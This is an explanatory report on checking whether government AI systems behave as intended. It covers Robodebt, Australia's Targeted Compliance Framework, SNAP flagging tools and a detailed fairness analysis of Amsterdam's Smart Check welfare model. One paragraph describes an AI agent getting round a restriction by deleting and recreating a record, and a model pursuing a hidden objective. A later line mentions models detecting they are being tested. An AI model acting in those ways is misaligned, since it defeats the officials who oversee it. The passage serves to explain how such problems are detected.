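# Making government AI systems behave as intended: detecting and limiting undesirable behaviour in public-sector models

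## Background: what it means for a government AI system to behave as intended

Public bodies use software to calculate benefit payments, pick out applications for an official to examine, summarise interviews and answer questions about the rules. A growing share of this software is called artificial intelligence (AI). United States federal agencies listed roughly 700 uses of AI in their 2023 inventory and 2,133 in their 2024 inventory, according to *Government Use of AI*, an overview by the American privacy advocacy group EPIC.

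An error in a government AI system can cost a person a month's food money or produce a demand for a debt that does not exist. Agencies, auditors and courts therefore need ways to check whether a system behaves as intended, and the methods available to them depend on how the system works. "Intended" is ambiguous, because a system can follow its designers' instructions exactly and still defeat the aim of the policy or break the law.

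### Three kinds of system

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts government AI into five types according to what each lets officials, auditors and citizens do. The five types fall into three broader kinds: systems that follow fixed rules, predictive models that score cases, and large language models.

In a fixed-rule system, people write the decision rules and programmers turn them into code. Scholars disagree about whether this counts as AI, but some of the best-documented failures of automated government involve such systems. A current example is Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies to job seekers on income support. They must complete certain tasks, such as attending appointments and applying for a minimum number of jobs. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*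 (2025), missing a task without a valid reason can result in a demerit point. After five demerits and two reviews of whether the requirements suit the person, the job seeker enters a "penalty zone". The next failure costs one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks' payment. After the third, the payment is cancelled and the person must wait four weeks to reapply. Officials or contractors check the person's excuse at several stages, but most of the process is automated, and the system's output can be the decision itself.

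A computer derives a predictive model's rules from records of past cases, so nobody writes them out in full. The model then gives each new case a score. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses such a model to assess the risk of child abuse or neglect. The model scores families from 1 to 20 using logistic regression, which multiplies each recorded fact by a number learned from past child-welfare records, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Staff see the score when they decide whether to investigate.

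In benefits work the output is more often a flag that marks a case for further checking. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that flags possible problems in cases under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-stamp scheme. Florida has similar plans, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026). Michigan's tool reviews payments before they go out, and a senior official told state senators that it had covered 17,500 payments in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The flag comes before the decision and determines which files an official opens.

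A large language model is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. It can play a part in a decision by summarising the file that an official reads or by drafting the letter that the person affected receives. When connected to other software, it can also look up records or start procedures over a series of steps, and such a system is usually called an agent. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a chatbot with hand-written rules. Its developers are now adding a language model that queries the state's databases to answer complicated questions, and they hope it will eventually coordinate the agents of different government bodies.

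Many agencies add human review, in which an official makes or confirms the decision after seeing the model's output. How much protection this gives depends on what the official can see. A caseworker who can open a flagged application can check its figures, but one who reads only a summary cannot tell what it left out.

### Specification, purpose and law

"Intended" behaviour can mean what a system's written specification says it should and should not do, what the government or legislature wanted the policy to achieve, or what the law permits. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much these can differ.

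Robodebt is the popular name for an automated debt-collection system that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. By law, most of these benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, which recipients reported fortnightly, but the tax office held totals for longer periods. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes, the software spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported, a method the parties to the case called income averaging.

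An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose a woman works for the first half of the financial year and earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then stops work to study, and for the other 13 fortnights she claims a benefit of $500 and truthfully reports no income. The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the software finds an apparent $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, an income of $1,000 should have cut it by $400. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × $400, or $5,200, although she owes nothing.

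The same tax record would fit a man who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year and hid it during his 13 fortnights on benefit. He really would owe $5,200. Because the annual total is the same in both cases, the system left it to recipients to show which one applied. It sent each person a letter asking them to confirm or correct the figures. If they did not reply, or their reply was insufficient, the software treated the average as their real income and raised the debt. Recipients often had great difficulty producing payslips and bank statements from several years earlier.

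Irregular income was normal among recipients who had earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme, reported on Austaxpolicy in 2023 that the share of these recipients with a stable income over the financial year was below 3% for youth payments, around 5% for the main unemployment payment and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to concede in 2019, had a history much like the invented one above. She worked full-time for half a year, then studied for half a year on a student benefit.

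The government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It later cancelled the debts and promised to refund the money. A 2021 settlement added A$112 million, and in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved up to A$548.5 million more.

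The system matched the records, computed the averages and sent the letters, as its specification required. But it served its purpose badly. It was meant to recover money that people had received by declaring their income incorrectly, and it also produced debts for overpayments that had never happened. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme eventually cost more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

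The legal failure is separate from the inaccuracy. In 2021 the court declared a debt decision invalid where it rested only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned at a constant rate. When officials recalculated from payslips and bank statements, they found that some recipients owed at least as much as the government had taken from them. Their original debts were still unlawful, because the government had no proper basis for asserting them at the time. The problem was also foreseeable, since government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

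A gap can also open after a system goes into service. Until 2022, Australian law required officials to reduce or cancel a job seeker's payment if the person persistently missed compulsory tasks without a reasonable excuse. An amendment in April 2022 made this discretionary and required officials to consider the person's circumstances first. The agencies did not update the software behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, and the Ombudsman found that it kept cancelling payments automatically, unlawfully ending the income support of 964 people. The software still met its specification, which was based on the old law. When the responsible department set conditions for restarting the paused parts of the framework, it named two standards. DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* says that processes and software must "operate as intended and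 in line with the law".

Purpose is often harder to define than law. Under President Trump's tax and spending law, most American states with a SNAP payment error rate of at least 6% will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of benefit costs. The national rate, which counts underpayments as well as overpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, and most of the errors are unintentional. A flagging tool may help a state pay people the right amount, but it may also serve the state's budget if extra demands for documents drive away people who qualify, a risk raised by a financial adviser whom Blake quotes. A specification that requires only a lower error rate leaves open which of these purposes the tool should serve.

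### Kinds of undesirable behaviour

The simplest kind of undesirable behaviour is individual error, a wrong output about one person, which can happen on a large scale. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system sent automated notices to tens of thousands of residents accusing them of wrongly taking unemployment benefits. In 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement covering 3,000 people wrongly accused of fraud. Michigan Public reports that more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they could not pay the amounts claimed.

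Errors may also affect some groups more than others, even when no rule mentions those groups. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-written rule refusing a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women who have taken maternity leave. A predictive model can have the same effect through unexamined patterns in old records.

Language models can also invent or omit facts. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to help business owners with local regulations, but it wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city had not tested it enough on the law it was supposed to explain. Omissions are harder to catch than inventions because there is no statement to check.

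A system that can take actions may work around a restriction instead of stopping. For instance, an agent told not to alter a record without approval might delete the record and create a new one. The last kind of undesirable behaviour is pursuing a hidden objective, which is an aim the model has learned that its developers did not want and its ordinary answers do not reveal. Researchers study hidden objectives by planting one in a model and asking others to find it. A high rate of correct answers is evidence against ordinary error, but not against either of these problems.

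### Measuring wrong flags

A few measures describe most of what can go wrong with systems that flag cases, and people easily confuse them. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 benefit applications, 700 are incorrect and need checking. A model flags 70% of those 700 and 10% of the 9,300 correct applications.

| | Needs checking | Nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 490 | 930 | 1,420 |
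| Not flagged | 210 | 8,370 | 8,580 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property the model looks for, here 700 out of 10,000, or 7%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the model flags, 930 out of 9,300, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who don't have the property, 930 out of 1,420, or about 65%. The false positive share is the proportion of the whole group that the model wrongly flags, 930 out of 10,000, or 9.3%.

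The false positive rate is the chance that an honest applicant will be flagged. An official reviewing a flagged file needs the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged files that contain no error, and may be surprised to learn that it is about two in three. The model still finds far more errors than random selection would. Of the 1,420 applications it flags, 490 are incorrect, while officials who picked 1,420 at random would find about 99. Whether 930 wrong flags are acceptable depends on what a flag does to a person, since a stopped payment is more serious than a second look at the file.

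The false discovery rate also depends heavily on the base rate. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of incorrect applications that the model catches and *f* for the false positive rate,

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*].

If 2,000 of the 10,000 applications were incorrect instead of 700, the same model would produce 1,400 correct flags and 800 wrong ones, and its false discovery rate would drop from 65% to 36%. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same false positive rate but very different false discovery rates. This is why fairness measures can conflict, as Amsterdam found with its welfare application model.

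A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a system. In the worked example, the model classifies 88.6% of applications correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would score 93%. EPIC cites an audit which found that a commercial fraud-detection system had wrongly flagged 600,000 eligible benefit claimants, and adds that the system was 46% accurate. The meaning of that figure depends on whether it is a share of flagged claims or of all claims. The early figures from Michigan are also incomplete. The official who described the SNAP tool said that about 1,500 case reads had caught more than $150,000 of potential payment errors, roughly $100 a read, but judging the tool also requires the number of correct payments it flagged. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the agency for evidence that the tool works, and has asked whether it makes mistakes with complicated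 applications or with applicants whose first language is not English.

### Looking inside a model and changing its conduct

Interpretability methods are ways of finding out how a model reaches its output. One approach is to design the model so that people can read it. Auditors of the Allegheny model can look at the number attached to each fact and see which facts raise a family's score, though most people could not follow a formula with thousands of variables. For models too complex to read, researchers examine the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model computes its output, and the activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes a particular input. A researcher might look for a pattern in the activations that tracks an applicant's sex, then remove the pattern and see whether the output changes. This requires white-box access, the ability to inspect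 weights and activations. An agency that rents a model from a company often has only black-box access, which lets it send inputs and read outputs. Asking a language model to explain itself is no substitute for examining its weights and activations because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, the explanation may not reflect the actual basis of the output.

Behavioural training is further training that rewards or demonstrates desired behaviour so that a model shows it more often. A language model first learns from a large body of general text. Its developer then adjusts the weights, using examples of good replies or scores for the model's own replies, to make behaviour such as refusing improper requests or admitting ignorance more common. This changes the model's tendencies, but nobody can tell from the new weights where the trained behaviour will hold. In a fixed-rule system, by contrast,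 a programmer who adds a line can work out which cases it will affect. Government bodies mostly receive models whose developers have already trained them this way.

### Proof, testing and monitoring

Evidence about a system's behaviour can come from proof, testing or monitoring, which differ in strength. A proof shows that a property holds for every possible input. A test shows how the system behaved on a sample of cases, and monitoring shows how it behaves in use. What each method can establish depends on the kind of system.

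| | Proof over all inputs | Testing on a sample | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Possible: the code matches a precise specification | Possible: compare outputs with decisions by legally trained staff | Appeals, complaints and audits of sampled decisions |
| Predictive models | Possible for narrow properties of the formula, not for accuracy | The main evidence: past cases with known outcomes | Results of checks on flagged cases and on a random sample of the rest |
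| Large language models | Not for the content of the text; possible for limits in the surrounding software | The main evidence before use, but a small part of the possible inputs | Sampled outputs against the original documents; live oversight of agents |

Proof is most useful for systems that follow fixed rules. An analyst can in principle prove that a program never cancels a payment without a recorded decision by an official, though this may take a lot of work because thousands of rules can interact. Such a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so proving that Robodebt's code averaged incomes correctly would not have made the scheme lawful. For a simple predictive model, an analyst can prove that a certain fact never raises the score, but not that the people the model flags have made errors, because that depends on what those people did. Nobody has a mathematical definition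 of "this summary leaves out nothing important", so an analyst cannot prove that a language model's summary meets that standard. Developers can still restrict the software around the model, for example by giving an agent no permission to issue payments, and prove that the restriction holds.

Testing on a sample can put a likely upper limit on a system's failure rate, but it can't guarantee that the system will never fail. If 300 randomly chosen cases produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1%, because a system that failed once in a hundred cases would get through 300 without a failure only about 5% of the time. Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 payments in three months, so a 1% failure rate would affect 175 households. Marketplace, an American radio programme, calls the AI systems that states are buying to scan food-stamp applications untested.

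Even this bound holds only if the tested cases resemble the later ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built or tested on and those it handles in use, and a new benefit rule or a rise in unemployment is enough to cause it. A provider's general benchmarks are even weaker evidence, as the MyCity chatbot shows. Testers can learn more from a given number of cases with a counterfactual test, in which they run the same case twice with one attribute changed, such as the person's sex, and compare the outputs. A language model may also detect that it is probably being tested, which is called test awareness, and this may change its behaviour.

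Monitoring covers real cases, but by the time it detects an error, someone may already have been harmed. It also tends to reveal more about flagged cases than unflagged ones. Officials open flagged applications and learn whether the flag was right, but they won't find any of the 210 missed errors in the worked example unless the agency also checks some unflagged files. For AI agents, Rystrøm and colleagues argue that evaluation after the event is not enough, and that agencies need to be able to watch a running system and intervene.

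Monitoring helps only if someone looks for the right problems and acts on what they find. The quality checks at both agencies that run the Targeted Compliance Framework failed to identify the unlawful cancellations. In Robodebt, about 29 tribunal decisions against income averaging had clearly signalled a problem by the end of May 2017. The government didn't appeal them, yet it kept using the method for another two and a half years.

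DEWR, Australia's employment department, restarted two elements of the Framework on 26 October 2026 and expects to restart the rest in early 2027. One of the restarted elements is the cancellation of payments when people fail to meet a "reconnection requirement" within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objects that the department has not adequately shown how its processes deal with unfair and unlawful decisions. The group says more than 80,000 payments were cancelled in one year before the pause. At that volume, a 1% error rate would mean 800 payments wrongly stopped each year.

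## Amsterdam's welfare application model: a readable design, a correction for bias and a failed pilot

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a predictive model to select benefit applications for investigation. Dutch authorities already had a bad record with such tools. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, recounts that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles in the child care benefits system. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and the government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam had also used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

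Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser who used to investigate fraud, says more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by investigative journalists who audited the model, describes the city's goals as set out in its internal documents. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the underlying purpose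 was to keep people out of debt, since recipients must repay anything they receive in error, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible. One document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

*Researchworthiness*, the City of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch public register of algorithms, says that one enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application merited investigation. A second carried out the investigation, and an employee of another department made the decision. Because a flag alone did not lead to rejection, the main risk to applicants was the investigation itself, along with any delay in payment while it lasted.

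### A score that officials can read

Smart Check calculated its score from 15 features, including the applicant's earlier benefits, total assets and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies, which are harmless-looking facts that correlate with a protected characteristic, as a postal code can with ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. Smart Check flagged any application scoring above 0.56.

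The city chose a type of model called an explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, first released as software. In its general form the model calculates

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*₁₅(*x*₁₅) + a few terms *g*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *p* is the score, a number between 0 and 1, and each *x* is one fact about the applicant. Each *g* is a curve that gives the number of points a fact adds or subtracts, and β₀ is a starting value, the same for everyone. The pairwise terms cover combinations, such as having few assets and many addresses. The logistic regression used in Allegheny County multiplies each fact by one fixed number, so its curves are all straight lines. In an explainable boosting machine, a curve can take any shape, such as flat up to three addresses and steep after that. The software starts with flat curves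 and cycles through the facts many times, adjusting one curve at a time in very small steps that each reduce the error on the training cases.

An example with an invented applicant shows how an official would read a score. The starting value is −0.40. Earlier benefits add 0.50, assets subtract 0.20, the number of addresses adds 0.45 and all other factors together subtract 0.10. The total is 0.25, which converts to a score of 0.562, just above the threshold. Without the points for addresses, the total would be −0.20 and the score 0.45, so the applicant was selected for investigation because of the number of addresses. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations exact, because the list of contributions is the calculation itself. An official could give that list to the applicant, who could point out that two of the addresses were clerical errors.

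A readable model is also easier for outsiders to examine. The journalists obtained several versions of Amsterdam's model and created a hypothetical welfare recipient to see how the model would score an individual applicant.

But the curves depend on the labels and can't show whether those labels were right. The address curve would rise if people with many addresses made more mistakes, but also if past investigators had been quicker to find fault with such people. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Nationality had no curve, so nobody could see from the curves how the 15 features together affected people of different nationalities. The curves also can't show how often the model will be wrong about new applicants. To find that out, the city had to run the model on new applications and check the results.

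### The test without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications to see which flags were correct, and their findings did not affect the applicants.

To judge whether the errors fell evenly, the city chose the false positive share, the proportion of a whole group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered this more a measure of the efficiency of the model's predictions than of their effect on vulnerable groups. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) contains a decision tree for choosing a measure. For interventions that can hurt people, it offers the false positive share to those concerned about everyone in a group, the false discovery rate to those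 concerned about the people flagged, and the false positive rate to those concerned about people with nothing wrong. The handbook also mentions a practical advantage of the false positive share, which is that an agency can calculate it by checking the flagged files and counting the applicants, without knowing how many cases the model missed.

At an earlier step in the same tree, developers decide whether they trust their labels. If they don't, the tree leads to a different approach based on cause and effect. Given what the city admitted about its labelling, Smart Check's developers had reason to hesitate at that step.

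The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

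Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first model. The last two rows follow from them.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 47% | 60% |
| Share of investigation-worthy cases flagged (calculated) | 44% | 59% |

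Both measures are based on the same wrong flags, so dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of the group with nothing wrong. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, which leaves a base rate of 47%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, which leaves 60%. These base rates are similar to that of the training data, where more than half the cases had the label "investigation-worthy", and far above the roughly 7% of people whom caseworkers flagged in ordinary practice.

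Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on three of the four published measures. The exception was the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistaken, which was higher for Dutch applicants. But the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong as a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong.

The city's chosen standard was to equalise the false positive share, which is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of people with nothing wrong. Because that proportion is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, meeting the standard would have required a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Other data scientists at the City of Amsterdam set a different standard for a model that prioritises reports of illegal holiday rentals. They reasoned that an investigation is a burden and should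 happen only when necessary, so they compared false positive rates and accepted a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. A version of Smart Check that equalised the false positive share would have fallen outside that range.

### Why the measures conflict

The reason is a mathematical identity that *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were consistent with the data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended.

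As before, *b* is a group's base rate, *c* the share of the cases needing checking that the model catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is *f*(1 − *b*) / *cb*. If *d* is the false discovery rate, the same ratio is *d* / (1 − *d*). Setting the two equal and solving for *f* gives

*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*d* / (1 − *d*)] × *c*.

For Dutch applicants the right-hand side is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, which is about 0.26, as in the table.

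If two groups have the same *f*, *d* and *c*, then *b* / (1 − *b*) must also be the same, and so must their base rates. So if the base rates differ, at least one of the three measures must differ too, unless the model makes no wrong flags or no correct flags.

This means the two groups can't be equal on all three measures, but they can be equal on any two. With Amsterdam's base rates, for example, a model could have a false positive rate of 25% and a false discovery rate of one in three for both groups if it caught 56% of the investigation-worthy Dutch cases but only 33% of the non-Dutch ones.

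Lighthouse Reports goes further than the identity supports. It argues that when base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates, in flagging rates or in both, and more generally that a gain on one definition of fairness always means a loss on another. If the city had cancelled a random quarter of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants, correct and wrong flags would have fallen in the same proportion, so the false discovery rate would have stayed at 33%. The false positive rate would have dropped from 44% to 33% and the share flagged from 53% to 40%, both closer to the Dutch figures. This would be a poor policy, since it treats people differently by nationality and misses more errors, but it would have reduced the gap in false positive rates without widening either of the other two gaps.

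A more accurate model could narrow every gap. The table below compares the first model with a hypothetical one that, in both groups, correctly flags 80% of the cases worth investigating and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch, in percentage points | First model | Hypothetical better model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.7 |
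| Share flagged | 18.5 | 9.1 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Share of investigation-worthy cases caught | 14.8 | 0 |
| Investigation-worthy cases among the unflagged | 11.9 | 8.5 |

A developer can therefore improve all these measures together, but cannot bring them all to zero. The trade-off that Lighthouse Reports describes commonly appears when a developer shifts flags from one group to another without making the model better at telling correct applications from incorrect ones, as Amsterdam did in its correction.

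### Reweighting the training cases

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not reduce the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. In the standard version, devised by the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, the weight of a case depends on its group and its label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

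The numerator is the share of cases that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. During training, the software multiplies each case's contribution to the model's error by that case's weight, as *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes. In an invented set of 1,000 training cases, 600 are Western and 500 are investigation-worthy.

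| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
| Western, nothing wrong | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, nothing wrong | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as investigation-worthy, although the real shares are 43% and 60%.

Amsterdam adjusted its weights in these four directions, giving Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among investigation-worthy cases, and doing the reverse among the others. The city's fairness handbook also names the Kamiran and Calders method as an example of a technique for reducing bias before training. The pattern of weights fits the standard formula, but Lighthouse Reports gives only their direction, not their size, so it is unclear whether the city applied the formula unchanged.

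Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Reweighting is not Harmless* that, for a logistic regression with group membership among its inputs, reweighting shifts the scores of everyone in a group by the same amount on the log-odds scale, towards the overall base rate. With the invented figures above, a non-Western applicant's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, below Smart Check's threshold of 0.56, and a Western applicant's score would rise from 0.50 to 0.57, above the threshold. Reweighting thus pushes a model towards flagging all groups equally often, but Amsterdam had chosen a different measure of fairness.

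The researchers then tested the method on simulated data, in which they knew the correct label of every case. In one setting, a fifth of the population belonged to a group in which 13.5% were true cases, against 10% of everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the smaller group, where the rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the size of the gap would have seen an improvement with no drawback. If the labels undercount one group's true cases, the same shift may correct an error, and Amsterdam could not be sure whether this was true of its own labels.

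Unlike the models in these simulations, Smart Check had no information about nationality, so the weights could act only through features associated with it. Changing the curve for the number of addresses, for example, changes the score of everyone with that address history, whatever their nationality. Ionescu and colleagues warn that the weights may have different effects when a model works through such proxies, and cite theoretical work suggesting that these effects become less predictable.

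The correction worked on the city's measure: the false positive share became almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The disparity between men and women remained because the city had not tried to correct it. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting increased that difference. The city did not know this because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

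In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the live pilot, the city wrote in the public register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's register entry. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

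Smart Check missed its main targets. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it. The applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those flagged by caseworkers. The disparities had also reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to test and refine the model. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop. The city estimates it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

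The rise in investigations is the easier failure to explain. The model learned from cases that someone had already thought suspicious enough to investigate, and more than half of them were investigation-worthy. In the pilot it scored everyone who applied. This severe distribution shift changes the probability that a given score represents. Suppose that half the training cases were positive, that 7% of ordinary applications are, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. The odds that an applicant with a given score needs checking then fall by a factor of about 13, so a score of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of about 9%. The city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94 for it to still represent a probability of 56%.

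That calculation probably overstates the problem. The 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and they may have missed some applications that needed checking. The model's results were also about the same as the caseworkers', and they would have been far worse if only about a tenth of its flags had been correct. Still, the calculation fits Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The test on the 2021–22 applications should have given some warning, since it also used applications from outside the training set.

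A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the reversed disparities, whose cause is less clear. The weights may have overcorrected. They compensated for a difference in the training data, where non-Dutch cases were much more likely to be labelled investigation-worthy. If that difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, the same correction would push too many Dutch applicants over the threshold. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from those of 2021–22 in ways that affected men and women unequally.

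Staff may also have judged flags differently in the pilot than in the earlier test, which would change the measured errors even if the model stayed the same. The pilot produced more wrong flags on women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern the city had found among its caseworkers. Both sets of outcomes came from real investigations, whereas in the earlier test investigators re-examined old applications with nothing at stake.

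Some of the reversal may also be due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If the shares were 20% and 24.4%, which is the same relative difference, the chance would be about one in thirty. The percentage difference alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a gap is due to chance. The city was also comparing several pairs of groups, which makes at least one such gap more likely. Given this uncertainty, De Koning's request for another year makes sense, but so does the decision to refuse it, because the extra evidence would have come from investigating real applicants.

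### An audit from aggregate tables

Outsiders know this much about Smart Check because the city cooperated. Lighthouse Reports requested the documents and code in January 2023 and received them at once. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records, so the two sides agreed on a workaround. The journalists sent tests they had written to city officials, who ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as, to its knowledge, a first.

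The totals were counts of correct and wrong flags, and of correct and wrong decisions not to flag. They were broken down in eight ways, including by gender, citizenship, parenthood and three age limits. The city supplied them for the training and test data, the test without consequences and the pilot, and for the model before and after reweighting. The journalists could use them to calculate every fairness measure, including ones the city had not chosen, which is how they found the disparity for parents.

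Totals leave other questions unanswered. Separate tables for women and for non-Western applicants cannot be combined into one for non-Western women. Totals at a threshold of 0.56 do not show what would have happened at 0.7, and they do not let anyone reread the files to check whether investigators labelled them consistently. The journalists also had to trust the city's numbers. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

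Rotterdam was less cooperative than Amsterdam, but journalists were eventually able to experiment more freely with its welfare fraud model, which was built by the consultancy Accenture. Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code, and officials sent some key information by accident, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023). The reporters could then run the model on anonymised data about residents and test particular scenarios (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). In Amsterdam, however, journalists could compare the model's flags with what investigators later found. Without such outcomes, an auditor can show whom a model targets but not how often it is wrong.

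### Objections to the whole project

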